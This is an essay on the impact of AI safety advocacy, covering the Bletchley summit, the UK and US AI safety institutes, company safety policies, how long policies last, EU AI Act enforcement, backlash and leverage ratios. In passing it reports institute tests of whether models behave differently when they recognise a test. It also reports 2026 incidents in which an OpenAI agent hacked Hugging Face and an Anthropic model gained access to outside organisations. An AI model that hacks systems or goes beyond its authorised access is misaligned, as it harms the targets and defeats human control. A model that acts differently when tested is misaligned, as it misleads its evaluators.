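Before the Bletchley summit, Clifford wrote that governments needed to build expertise in AI safety internationally and that the summit might speed this up. According to The Star, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since formed institutes similar to the UK's, and the United States has one too. Several of these countries also used the name "AI Safety Institute", which is good evidence that they were following a common model, but weaker evidence that they would not otherwise have tested AI.

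The American case is the least clear. TIME says the United States emulated Britain, but its later article says the two institutes began at the same time. The White House announced its institute on 1 November, after Sunak had promised a British institute but a day before the British one opened. American officials could have copied the taskforce, which had been running for months. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's cyber security agency who attended the summit, suggests that it forced the United States to act. A vice president travelling to London would have wanted something to announce. But Biden's executive order and the companies' July commitments already pointed towards government testing, so the summit may have brought the American institute forward by only a few months.

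Singapore gave the work to an existing agency, so Australia is more likely to have copied the British institute. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, met government leaders in Australia in 2025, and the country opened its own centre the next year. Olivia Shen, who helped to organise the visit, told the *New York Times* that the British institute had become a template. Her role may incline her to think the visit mattered, but the order of events supports her.

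If the British institute had not existed, there is perhaps a 75% chance that the United States would still have had a testing body by the end of 2024, and a 40% chance that Australia would have one by now. The most useful check would be Australian cabinet papers from before Leung's visit. If they already contained a budget for a centre, the estimate for Australia should be nearer 90%.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

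Britain's influence on the summit is easier to establish than anyone's influence on the British government. Two weeks beforehand, Sunak was urging other governments to agree that AI could do "catastrophic harm", as Milligan and Deutsch reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Martin thought that without Bletchley there would have been no summit, since no other country was bidding to hold one. The G7 and the UN were discussing AI, but neither had made severe risks its main subject.

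The governments also commissioned a scientific report, which Bengio agreed to chair, and planned two more summits. Clifford told MPs that the hosts, South Korea and France, had accepted "on the basis of it being the AI safety summit", but the later summits focused less on safety. The Seoul meeting in May 2024 kept safety on the agenda but gave innovation and inclusion equal weight. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and concentrated on investment and public benefit. Britain and the United States refused to sign its declaration, and Britain complained that the text did too little on national security. India held an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, which focused mainly on economic development.

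Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its own body the AI Security Institute. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, treated this as a retreat from safety. It was a retreat for people concerned with bias, because ministers said the institute would no longer work on it. In 2023 Clifford had told MPs that bias was a safety risk, and the taskforce had demonstrated at Bletchley that a model gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed working class. But safety advocates lost little except the name, because the institute kept its work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

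The institute has also grown. Mian described funding of £100 million over two financial years and a promise to keep up that rate until 2030. By May 2026 the institute had about 100 staff and £360 million in government backing, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million for the year. In October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million. The institute's testers try to break models' safeguards and report the weaknesses to the companies. They also measure how well models carry out long cyberattacks, including one on a simulated company network that takes a skilled person about 20 hours. Other tests examine whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

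On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. He said he wanted an agreement on AI when Britain hosts the G20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

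This is unusually direct evidence of the institute's influence, because Burnham named his source. Others can claim some of the credit. The MP Liam Byrne pointed out, in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, that a recent committee report on AI safety had set out many of the same principles. Burnham also mentioned a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before that he said involved AI. He might have called for international rules that month without the letter, but with less authority to talk about loss of control.

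The parts of the Bletchley agenda with their own staff lasted longest. The institute has operated under three prime ministers from two parties, and Bengio's report became the International AI Safety Report, with more than 100 expert contributors. The focus of each summit depended on the host's interests, and two of the three later hosts preferred other topics.

### What companies promised at Bletchley

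Nine companies agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford told MPs that the agreement was not binding and that companies could "walk away from it tomorrow". Much of it was not new. Seven of the nine had made safety commitments at the White House in July, and three had already promised Britain access. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, with some outside help, before any government asked it to. The Bletchley agreement added two companies, France's Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI, and gave governments a recognised role as testers.

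The companies kept control of the terms. Britain first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, and the companies refused. Clifford told MPs in November that Britain was "not asking at this stage" for weights because the tests did not need them. TIME later reported that Britain had asked for them earlier and that officials privately considered the request a mistake. Clifford's answer was accurate, but an evaluator relying on it would not have known that the companies had refused a request. Britain did get the companies to agree not to log its tests.

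By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch. It often did not publish its results or say whether companies had acted on them. There is therefore good evidence that the agreements led to tests, but weak evidence that the tests made the models safer.

### Which safety policies would exist anyway

At Seoul, 16 companies made a more specific promise. Each would publish a policy, before the Paris summit, explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. The dates on which the largest developers first published such policies give a rough test of whether the summits mattered:

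| Company | First policy of this kind | Position relative to the summits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Before Bletchley |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | After Bletchley, before Seoul |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Days before Seoul |
| Meta, Microsoft and Amazon | February 2025 | Just before the Paris deadline |
| xAI | February 2025 | Draft only |

Before the Bletchley summit, Britain had also asked companies to describe their safety practices, and most of the leading ones did so in late October 2023. They mainly described what they were already doing, and few said what would make them stop developing or deploying a model.

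Anthropic's policy can't be credited to either summit, unless the company was preparing for Bletchley. Anthropic had worked on the policy with evaluators from Christiano's research centre, so safety researchers have a better claim than diplomats to the original idea. A week before Bletchley, OpenAI announced that it was working on a policy. The summit may have influenced the timing, but OpenAI also had another reason to follow, because its main rival had just published a policy. The date of Google DeepMind's policy suggests that the company wanted something to show in Seoul.

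The evidence that the Seoul pledge had an effect is strongest for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which all published in the last fortnight between the two summits. If each had picked a fortnight at random, the chance of all three picking the last one would be less than 1 in 6,000, so the deadline almost certainly determined when they published. Some signatories, including Mistral, still missed it.

Without the Bletchley and Seoul summits, the chance of publishing a safety policy by February 2025 was perhaps 98% for Anthropic, 90% for OpenAI, 75% for Google DeepMind, and 30% each for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. For the last three, the pledge may have brought publication forward by only about 11 months, because California's SB 53 would have required large developers to publish a safety plan from January 2026 even without the pledge. But SB 53 was easier to pass because most leading companies were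 already publishing such plans, partly as a result of the Seoul pledge.

The dates are weaker evidence of what the policies changed inside the companies. Drafts from before May 2024 would help answer both questions. If Meta already had a policy awaiting approval when it signed in Seoul, the 30% estimate for Meta should at least double. If its staff started writing only as the deadline approached, the estimate should fall, and the policy would be more likely to describe existing practice than to restrict it.

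## Reversal, dilution and weak implementation

When a law passes, most of its benefits are still in the future. A later government may repeal it, legislators may delay or narrow it, and the agency in charge may barely enforce it. An estimate of advocacy's impact therefore has to allow for durability, which is how long a policy stays in force and is enforced.

### The durability calculation

Suppose a policy does one unit of good in each year of full enforcement and has a 10% chance of repeal each year. It has a 90% chance of surviving one year, 81% of surviving two and 35% of surviving ten. Adding these chances for all ten years gives 5.9 units of expected benefit instead of ten. If weak enforcement halves the benefit, 2.9 units remain.

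The enforcement figure should be the share of its intended benefit that the policy achieves, which may differ from the share of companies that comply. If nine of ten AI developers obey a testing rule and the tenth has the most dangerous model, the rule may achieve much less than 90% of its intended benefit.

The calculation so far assumes that without the win there would have been no such policy. Suppose instead that there was a 30% chance, in each of the ten years, of having the same policy anyway. That accounts for three of the 5.9 units, so the win adds only 2.9, or 1.4 with half the benefit lost to weak enforcement. In general:

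expected gain = annual value × share of benefit achieved × sum over the years of (S − C)

Here S is the chance that the policy is in force in a given year after a win, and C is the same chance after a defeat. Analysts who credit a campaign with bringing a policy forward by a few years assume that C soon equals S. If a defeated policy would have stayed out of force for decades, they undervalue the win.

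The annual value should account for changes made before adoption. For example, California's legislators dropped mandatory audits from SB 53 before passing it, so an estimate based on the final law already excludes the audits' value and should not subtract it again.

### What happens after a close vote

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff measured S and C for American state policies. Freitas-Groff's *How long do policy changes matter* summarises the study, which covers more than 800 policies put to referendums since 1900 where the vote was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Policies that barely passed should resemble those that barely failed in most other ways, so comparing the two groups (a regression discontinuity design) shows the effect of passing.

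A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. Many of the failed policies passed in the following years or decades, but then the gap mostly stopped narrowing. It was above 40 points after 20, 40 and 100 years. Over the first century, a narrow win therefore added an average of roughly 40 years or more with the policy in place.

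This is much longer than analysts of advocacy usually assume. Freitas-Groff says they typically credit a win with about five extra years, and he quotes one report on ballot initiatives that used four. His own estimate is at least 100 years, but it assumes that the trend continues beyond the period he observed. When a commenter objected that a policy can lose its value while it is still law, he accepted that 50 to 100 years might be reasonable.

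The results were similar across subjects and for left-wing and right-wing policies. Freitas-Groff thinks policies last mainly because people stop paying attention to them after the vote. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds or that policies built up their own support. Policies that affected more people or had more news coverage before the election cycle were less persistent.

For that reason, AI laws will probably be less durable than the average policy in the study. Attention to AI has grown since the first laws passed, and every major incident gives legislators a reason to reopen them. Members of Congress can also negotiate, unlike voters in a referendum. Freitas-Groff found that bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, which raises C for at least part of what a group wanted. A rule that covers models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation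 could become useless within a few years if developers learn to build dangerous models with less.

The study also records only whether a policy, or some version of it, was in place, not how well it was enforced.

### Which reforms last

*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) follows what happened to American reforms after Congress passed them. Airline deregulation lasted. Congress abolished the board that had set fares and routes, and airlines rebuilt their businesses around competition, so few people had both the means and the motive to restore the old system. The 1986 tax reform removed many special tax breaks but left Congress free to grant new ones, which it did over the following years. Patashnik concludes that reforms are more likely to last if they break up the institutions that supported the old policy and lead companies and officials to invest in the new one.

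Patashnik's account is probably a better guide than Freitas-Groff's to rules that cost AI companies money. Patashnik studied reforms that took benefits from organised groups, which do not forget such reforms, and AI companies are organised too. That may be why his account seems to conflict with Freitas-Groff's finding that policies last because people forget them.

Most federal programmes face a further risk because they need new funding every year. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) studied US domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 and found that they were more vulnerable when the party balance in Congress had shifted away from that of the Congress that created them. An AI testing institute is exposed in a way that a disclosure law is not, because legislators can starve it of funding without voting to abolish it.

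### The remains of the 2023 executive order

An executive order is easier to reverse than a law because the next president can revoke it alone. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. In the revoking order, in the Federal Register (2025), Trump ended a long list of Biden's policies at once and complained about border policy and "climate extremism". The AI order was a target in its own right, though. Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, a law firm's briefing, notes that the revocation had been expected for months.

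According to The Washington Times (2026), Trump had revoked 104 of Biden's 162 executive orders by the end of his first year back in office, a pace it called unprecedented in modern times. Freitas-Groff mentions earlier research in which executive orders were repealed less often than state policies. An advocate relying on that research in 2023 would have been far too optimistic about how long Biden's orders would last.

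A constant yearly risk is also a poor model for executive orders, because most of the risk comes when the White House changes hands. In October 2023, a cautious advocate might have given the order a 50% chance of surviving the next inauguration. Its expected life up to January 2029 would then have been about 3.2 years, made up of 1.2 years under Biden and half of the next four-year term.

The compulsory reports on large models and computing clusters lasted even less time. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring them, so they could have been in force for about a year at most. The department proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump took office. On the earlier estimate, RAND had about a 36% chance of having been decisive for at least one provision in that part of the order. If that provision was the reporting duty, RAND's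 expected contribution was roughly four months of reporting. Assuming that the duty would last ten years would have overstated this by a factor of ten.

Revoking the order did not close the US AI Safety Institute, which officials had set up inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He presented the change as a break with regulation and told the center to concentrate on assessing foreign models and on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It remained the main point of contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models.

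The institute had staff and working agreements with companies, while the reporting duty had only an unfinished rule, which fits Patashnik's account. The institute's work was also useful to an administration worried about China. But it survived as a small body with a budget of about $10 million a year, and its tests were voluntary. An advocate who helped create it can claim credit for several more years of testing, though each year was less valuable than it would have been under a larger body with legal powers.

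Some of the order's other effects continued through new documents. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's instructions on how agencies should use AI, but kept the requirement for each agency to have a chief AI officer. The revocation was therefore not a total loss, but most of what survived concerns the government's own use of AI, which was never the main interest of safety advocates.

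### Europe's two timetables

Legislators can change the EU AI Act only by passing another law. They made their first substantial changes in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
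| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties of general-purpose model makers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

A delay reduces a policy's expected benefit by a larger proportion than the time lost, because it removes the early years, when the policy is most likely to still be in force. In the earlier example, a 16-month delay removes 13% of the ten years but 20% of the expected benefit, assuming the risk of repeal also applies during the delay.

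The amendments narrowed the high-risk rules too. They redefined "safety component" so that fewer systems count as high-risk, and simplified what companies must register. They also let the Commission limit some requirements where product-safety law already gives equal protection. Separately, they replaced companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI with a duty to support such learning. But the same law banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, power over more systems. Anyone estimating the value of the whole Act should count those additions as well as the losses.

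### Why the general-purpose timetable held

In July 2025 a group of business leaders, quoted by Pinsent Masons, called for a two-year "clock-stop" of the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission refused, and its spokesperson said on 4 July that "there is no stop the clock", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. But that November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, so its public refusal does not explain why the general-purpose rules were not delayed.

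The official explanation is that the high-risk rules were not ready to apply. Companies were supposed to follow technical standards that the standards bodies had not finished, and national governments were supposed to appoint authorities to enforce the rules. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their point of contact would be. The general-purpose rules did not need those standards or national authorities. Their code of practice was finished in July 2025, and a single body in Brussels enforces them.

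Late standards explain the delay well, but they are not a reason to remove systems from a requirement's scope. Industrial opposition explains that narrowing better. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* describes how talks broke down in spring 2026 because Parliament's centre-right, backed by Germany, wanted machinery and medical devices to follow their own sectoral laws instead of the Act. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had called EU rules a "corset" on industrial AI. The high-risk rules affect manufacturers across Europe, while the general-purpose rules apply to a few dozen companies, the largest of which are American.

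Timing probably mattered too. When the Commission made its proposal, the general-purpose duties had already applied for three months and more than 20 companies had signed the code. Suspending those duties would have meant withdrawing rules that companies were already following, whereas the high-risk rules were still nine months away. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in spring 2026, during the talks. This came too late to explain the Commission's proposal, but it would have made extending the delay to the general-purpose rules harder to defend.

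Safety advocates opposed a delay, but the evidence that they prevented one is weak. Caroli and Uuk published their case against a delay on 10 July 2025, six days after the Commission refused one, although safety groups may have lobbied privately before then. There is perhaps a 90% chance that the general-purpose timetable would have stayed the same without safety advocates' work in 2025 and 2026. The Commission's internal drafts from autumn 2025 would be the best check on this estimate. If an early draft delayed both sets of rules, and officials removed the general-purpose delay after hearing from safety groups, the estimate should fall to about 50%.

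Advocates may deserve more credit for the design of the rules. If their earlier work helped create a separate regime with a central enforcer, it also helped make that regime durable. But the Commission had its own reasons to want the enforcement role, so this only slightly raises the estimates in the section on the EU Act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand information, test models, order companies to reduce risks, restrict a model's sale and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It quickly began demanding information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for makers of models with systemic risk. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* says more than 30 companies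 received requests.

A harder test came from the summer's incidents, in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Without its new powers, the office could only have made another request for voluntary disclosure.

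Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts the testing of unreleased models outside the AI Office's authority. If they are right, the rules would not cover some of the accidents that worry safety advocates most, and the Act would achieve a smaller share of the benefit even if every company complied. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

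Staffing is a further limit. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 employees in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. That is at most about two people for each company that received a request, and some of them have other duties. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 budget. The policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The July amendments call for the Commission to give the office "adequate" resources, but only in the non-binding preamble and without specifying a number.

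The AI Office also prefers persuasion. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where these discussions fall short. In October its procedural rules on fines were still a draft. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, explains that certain steps in an investigation would restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years. The extra time would help a small staff finish slow cases.

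A lack of early fines is weak evidence of failure, since large investigations take years and companies may improve their practices to avoid one. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants stricter enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. For now, an evaluator might assume the rules achieve 30% to 70% of their intended benefit. The estimate should rise towards 70% if the AI Office obtains access to a model and forces its maker to test or secure it differently. It should fall below 30% if the research exemption covers most of the work done before release.

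### Backlash

A win may also provoke opponents to fight back, as Teles and Schmitt warned. Freitas-Groff studied state referendums and found suggestive evidence of a small effect of this kind on later votes on the same policy. He did not test whether a win on one issue makes related laws harder to pass. In AI policy, the clearest possible example of a backlash is Leading the Future, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

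The main evidence that safety bills provoked this spending is the committee's first target. In November 2025 the committee announced that it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, and it criticised his bill. Without the bill, it would have had little reason to single out a state assemblyman. The committee also launched about eight weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws, when companies that wanted preemption had just learned that they lacked the votes.

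But the choice of target does not show why donors funded Leading the Future. Andreessen Horowitz had already helped to fund Fairshake, a committee that spent heavily on behalf of the cryptocurrency industry in the 2024 elections, and a Fairshake strategist helped to lead Leading the Future, so the investors had a method they thought had worked. They also had many other state AI bills to worry about, on subjects such as discrimination, deepfakes and chatbots for children. With so much at stake in Washington, the AI industry would probably have spent on elections eventually.

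There is perhaps a 75% chance that the industry would have put at least $100 million into the 2026 elections even if safety advocates had never backed a state bill. There is strong evidence that the RAISE Act made Bores a target, but only weak evidence that safety bills led to the fund's creation. The estimate should rise above 90% if messages between the donors show that they were planning the fund before California's 2024 fight over SB 1047, and fall to about 40% if the messages show that they decided to pay for it because of that fight.

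The spending also provoked a response. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Some of that money might never have entered politics without Leading the Future, so the harm from the backlash depends on the balance between the two sides. It is also unclear how much election money changes policy. The Washington lobbying study found that resources explained little about who won, but it did not cover legislators who drop a bill because they fear a well-funded opponent. Comparing how many AI bills legislators sponsor before and after Leading the Future spends in their state could reveal some of this deterrence.

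Even a modest chance of backlash can matter when a later law is worth much more than the present one. Suppose a state law is worth 10 units after the discount for durability, and industry spending cuts the chance of a federal law worth 100 units by eight percentage points, a loss of 8 units. If there is a 25% chance that the state law provoked the spending, the expected cost is 2 units and the state law's net value is 8. If the state law certainly provoked the spending, its net value is 2.

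## Claims that small advocacy budgets steer large public ones

Governments have far more money than charities and can compel companies to act. Founders Pledge estimates that donors spent about $47 million a year on nuclear security between 2014 and 2020. One rough estimate of total spending, most of it by governments, is $4 billion. Advocates who improved how governments use slightly more than 1% of their share would affect as much money as all the donors gave. Charities cannot solve some problems on their own. GiveWell's *Nuclear weapons policy* points out that almost any progress on nuclear security requires a government to make a change or refrain from making one, so much of the grantmaking goes to policy work.

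The same argument applies to AI. A charity can pay researchers to test a model that a company chooses to share, but only a government can require the company to share it. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for strong safety laws. He argues that donors should put advocacy ahead of research because only political pressure can change the incentives of AI developers.

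A similar comparison can make civil service jobs look more impactful than they are. An official on £60,000 who helps to run a £100 million programme works with a budget more than 1,600 times her salary, but her impact is only what she does better than the next candidate would have done. The government would have paid someone that salary anyway, so what she gives up by taking the post is whatever she would have achieved in another job.

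### From 100 to 1.5

The leverage ratio is the public money that advocacy affects, divided by what the advocacy cost. Suppose a group spends £1 million pressing for a public AI institute, and the government then opens one with £100 million. The headline ratio is 100. To compare the campaign with an ordinary donation, a donor has to correct that figure:

corrected ratio = headline ratio × contribution × share of value that lasts × value of a public pound

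If the campaign raised the chance that the institute would be funded by ten percentage points, its expected effect is £10 million of public money. If later cuts and weak management destroy half the value, £5 million remains. If a pound the institute spends does 0.3 times as much good as a pound given to a well-chosen charity, the £1 million of advocacy did as much good as £1.5 million given to such a charity, for a corrected ratio of 1.5.

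| Input | Example | Lower value | Ratio | Higher value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 10 points | 2 points | 0.3 | 30 points | 4.5 |
| Share of value that lasts | 50% | 25% | 0.75 | 80% | 2.4 |
| Value of a public pound | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 | 5 |
| All three together | | | 0.025 | | 24 |

A ratio below 1 means that the donor should have given the money to the charity. With the other inputs unchanged, the ratio is below 1 when the contribution is less than 6.7 points. A contribution of five points, which seemed a generous starting figure for one group, would give a ratio of 0.75.

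Some of these inputs are much easier to estimate than others. Dated drafts and interviews might show that a group's contribution was probably between two and ten points. A few years of budgets and staff numbers will show how much of an institute has survived. The value of a public pound is harder to estimate because it depends on the size of the risk. That value matters less when a donor is choosing between two groups that want the same institute, because it is the same in both calculations. The ratio is therefore more useful for comparing advocacy groups with each other than with a malaria charity.

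### What the headline leaves out

Leverage claims are usually based on a victory and leave out the campaigns that failed. Suppose that campaigns like this one cost £1 million each and seek £100 million of public money, and that 40% win but 30% would have won without any advocacy. Each campaign then raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points, for an expected gain of £10 million, or ten times its cost. This figure already accounts for defeats because it uses the chances before the outcome is known. An evaluator who starts from a known win would instead use the one-in-four chance that the campaign was decisive, which gives an expected £25 million. She must then include the cost of the defeats. It takes 2.5 campaigns on average to get one win, at a total cost of £2.5 million, so the ratio is again ten. If she counted only the winning campaign's £1 million, the ratio would be 25, and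 the corrected ratio would rise from 1.5 to 3.75.

Other groups' costs are also easy to miss. Suppose four groups spent £1 million each and together raised the institute's chance by 20 points, but would have raised it by only ten if any one of them had stayed out. A donor deciding whether to fund one group, when the other three will campaign regardless, can reasonably use ten points, which gives a ratio of 1.5. A donor who pays for all four should use 20 points and £4 million, which gives a ratio of 0.75. If each group reports that it "unlocked" £100 million, their claims will total £400 million, four times what the institute received.

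The public money would also have been spent on something else without the advocacy. If a pound spent by the institute is worth 0.5 charitable pounds and the programme that lost the money was worth 0.2 per pound, the gain is 0.3 charitable pounds for each pound moved. If the Treasury took the money from university research that was just as useful, the gain is zero, even if the institute opens on time with its full budget.

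Sometimes a government would have spent most of the money without the advocacy. British ministers announced the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute before the best-known safety campaigns of 2023. A group that divided the taskforce's £100 million by its own budget to measure its impact would claim credit for a decision ministers had largely made already.

### Rules that bind private budgets

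The leverage ratio can also be too low, because it counts only public money. A government can enforce a safety rule with a small staff while companies spend far more to comply. Green-Lowe estimated that the law his group proposed would cost the government about $60 million a year and the AI industry about $1 billion. A ratio based on public spending would leave out the industry's share, about 94% of the total.

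Adding the companies' money to the ratio would be a mistake, though, because compliance is a cost. A rule that made companies spend $1 billion on useless paperwork would have the same leverage as one that made them spend it on preventing accidents. A better estimate for rules takes the harm prevented, subtracts what everyone spends, and multiplies the result by the advocates' contribution.

Green-Lowe roughly estimated that a 0.1% chance of avoiding a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion, valuing each life at $1 million. That is 1,000 times the industry's yearly compliance cost, but if the law reduced the risk by only a thousandth as much, the benefit would barely cover one year of that cost. People who expect AI to be very dangerous and the law to work will find almost any campaign for it worthwhile, even if the campaign's contribution is tiny. Those who doubt either assumption may not, and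 evidence about lobbying cannot settle the disagreement.

### The claim of 115 dollars per dollar

The National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy (NCRP), an American watchdog, wants foundations to give more to advocacy and community organising. Ranghelli's *Leveraging Limited Dollars*, written for the NCRP, reports that 110 organisations in 13 states received $231 million for this work over five years and used it to produce $26.6 billion in benefits, or $115 for every dollar. The return ranged from $89 per dollar in North Carolina to $157 in New Mexico.

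An earlier article, Ranghelli's *Measuring the Impacts of Advocacy and Community Organizing* (2009), describes the method. In each place, researchers asked nonprofits, foundations and community leaders to suggest groups until no new names came up. They kept groups that had existed for at least five years and had the equivalent of a full-time advocate. In the first round, in New Mexico, they asked groups for every win, and after that they asked each group for its five most important. They checked the value of each win, and the group's part in it, with officials, news reports and other sources. They added three more years of benefits for wins that would verifiably continue to produce them, such as a higher minimum wage. Then they divided the total value of the wins by everything the groups had spent on advocacy.

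This estimate was more careful than many such claims. It included the cost of campaigns that the groups lost, left out a law against the abuse of day labourers because the state had not enforced it, and put no monetary value on gains such as cleaner water.

The figures include the full value of every win in which one of the groups played a "significant or lead role". They are not adjusted for what would have happened without the groups, so a minimum-wage rise that was already likely to pass counted as much as one that passed only because of a group's work. Ranghelli acknowledges that the figures omit spending by coalition partners outside the sample and spending by the groups before the five years began. The sample also could not include groups that had failed and closed.

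Many of the benefits were not net gains to society. In New Mexico, $500 million of the $2.6 billion came from higher minimum wages, which employers or their customers paid for. The North Carolina total includes $327 million from a housing fund, made up of $51 million the fund spent, $232 million of building work and $44 million of tax revenue. This probably counts the fund's grants twice, once when the fund spent them and again as part of the building work they paid for.

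Three rough corrections, applied in turn, show how far the ratio could fall. If one win in eight depended on the groups, 115 becomes about 14. If 30% of the benefit is a net gain, that falls to 4.3. If partners outside the sample spent as much as the groups did, it falls to 2.2. Each input is a guess, but the result suggests that the groups could have been a good investment even if the headline ratio was about 50 times too high.

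In the Los Angeles Times' *Getting more back from giving*, NCRP's director, Aaron Dorfman, said the Los Angeles ratio of 91 was far above what donors get from funding direct services. To support this, NCRP would have to measure services in the same generous way, for example by counting the full value of the lives a clinic's patients went on to lead. The 2009 article does cite another study, by Shapiro and Mathur, that compared eight categories of grant. Grants for public affairs had the highest return, but it was only 22 to 1.

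Ranghelli wrote in 2009 that the ratio was not meant to be precise. The later paper concludes that the studies demonstrate substantial benefits "beyond a shadow of a doubt", a much stronger claim than the method can support.

### Carnegie and the Nunn–Lugar programme

In late 1991 Congress let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million to help the collapsing Soviet Union secure and destroy its nuclear weapons. The programme is usually named after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012), a foundation, claims that a report on how Soviet control of the weapons could break down "led to" the law.

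The dates are consistent with this. According to the Commonwealth Club, a public-affairs forum in California, researchers at Harvard and Stanford conceived the approach in 1990–91 with funding mainly from Carnegie. Ash Carter and William Perry, who later became secretaries of defense, led the work. The club also names an aide to each senator among the early contributors, along with Carnegie's president, David Hamburg. The aides' involvement shows that the researchers had access to the sponsors, but it makes Carnegie's contribution harder to isolate, since the aides might have pursued the idea without foundation support.

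Earlier that November, Nunn and Representative Les Aspin had proposed moving $1 billion of defence money into aid for the Soviet Union, but withdrew the plan when colleagues objected. Carter then briefed senators on the report's findings, and within days the Senate approved a smaller plan by 86 votes to 8. The sequence suggests that the research helped win over the Senate. But Nunn did not need persuading, and after the failed coup in Moscow that August, many senators could see the danger for themselves.

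Without the research, there was perhaps a 35% chance that Congress would have started such a programme by the end of 1991, and a 75% chance by the end of 1992. There is strong evidence that Carnegie's grantees contributed, and moderate evidence that they made the programme start sooner. A delay of even a few months could have mattered a great deal, because four new countries were inheriting the weapons.

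Most of the available testimony comes from people with reason to be proud of the programme. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013), a review of the programme's origins, draws on foundation reports (mostly Carnegie's), histories of arms control and the recollections of people involved in the law. Soskis found the recollections among the most helpful sources, along with a dissertation and a case study from the National Defense University. The best check would be the senators' own counts of support that November. If they already had a majority before Carter's briefings, the 35% should rise to about 80%.

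The cost is as uncertain as the contribution. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (2005) began a major programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983, long before the report. Suppose the report cost $1 million and the whole programme cost $40 million up to 1991. The headline ratio for the first year's $400 million would be 400 using the report's cost and 10 using the programme's. The report's cost leaves out the years in which the researchers gained their expertise and contacts, but the programme's full cost would be too high a figure for this one law because the programme had other aims.

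Nunn–Lugar nevertheless shows why leverage can be real. A charity could not have dismantled Soviet warheads however much it spent, so a public dollar spent on dismantling them may have been worth more than a charitable one. If it was worth twice as much, a small contribution to starting the programme would have been an excellent use of Carnegie's money.

### Researchers and advocates

Donors who accept that policy is worth influencing still have to decide how to influence it. In mid-2025 Green-Lowe argued in a series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, that AI governance had too many researchers and too few advocates. The first post was an appeal for money, because CAIP was 30 days from having to close.

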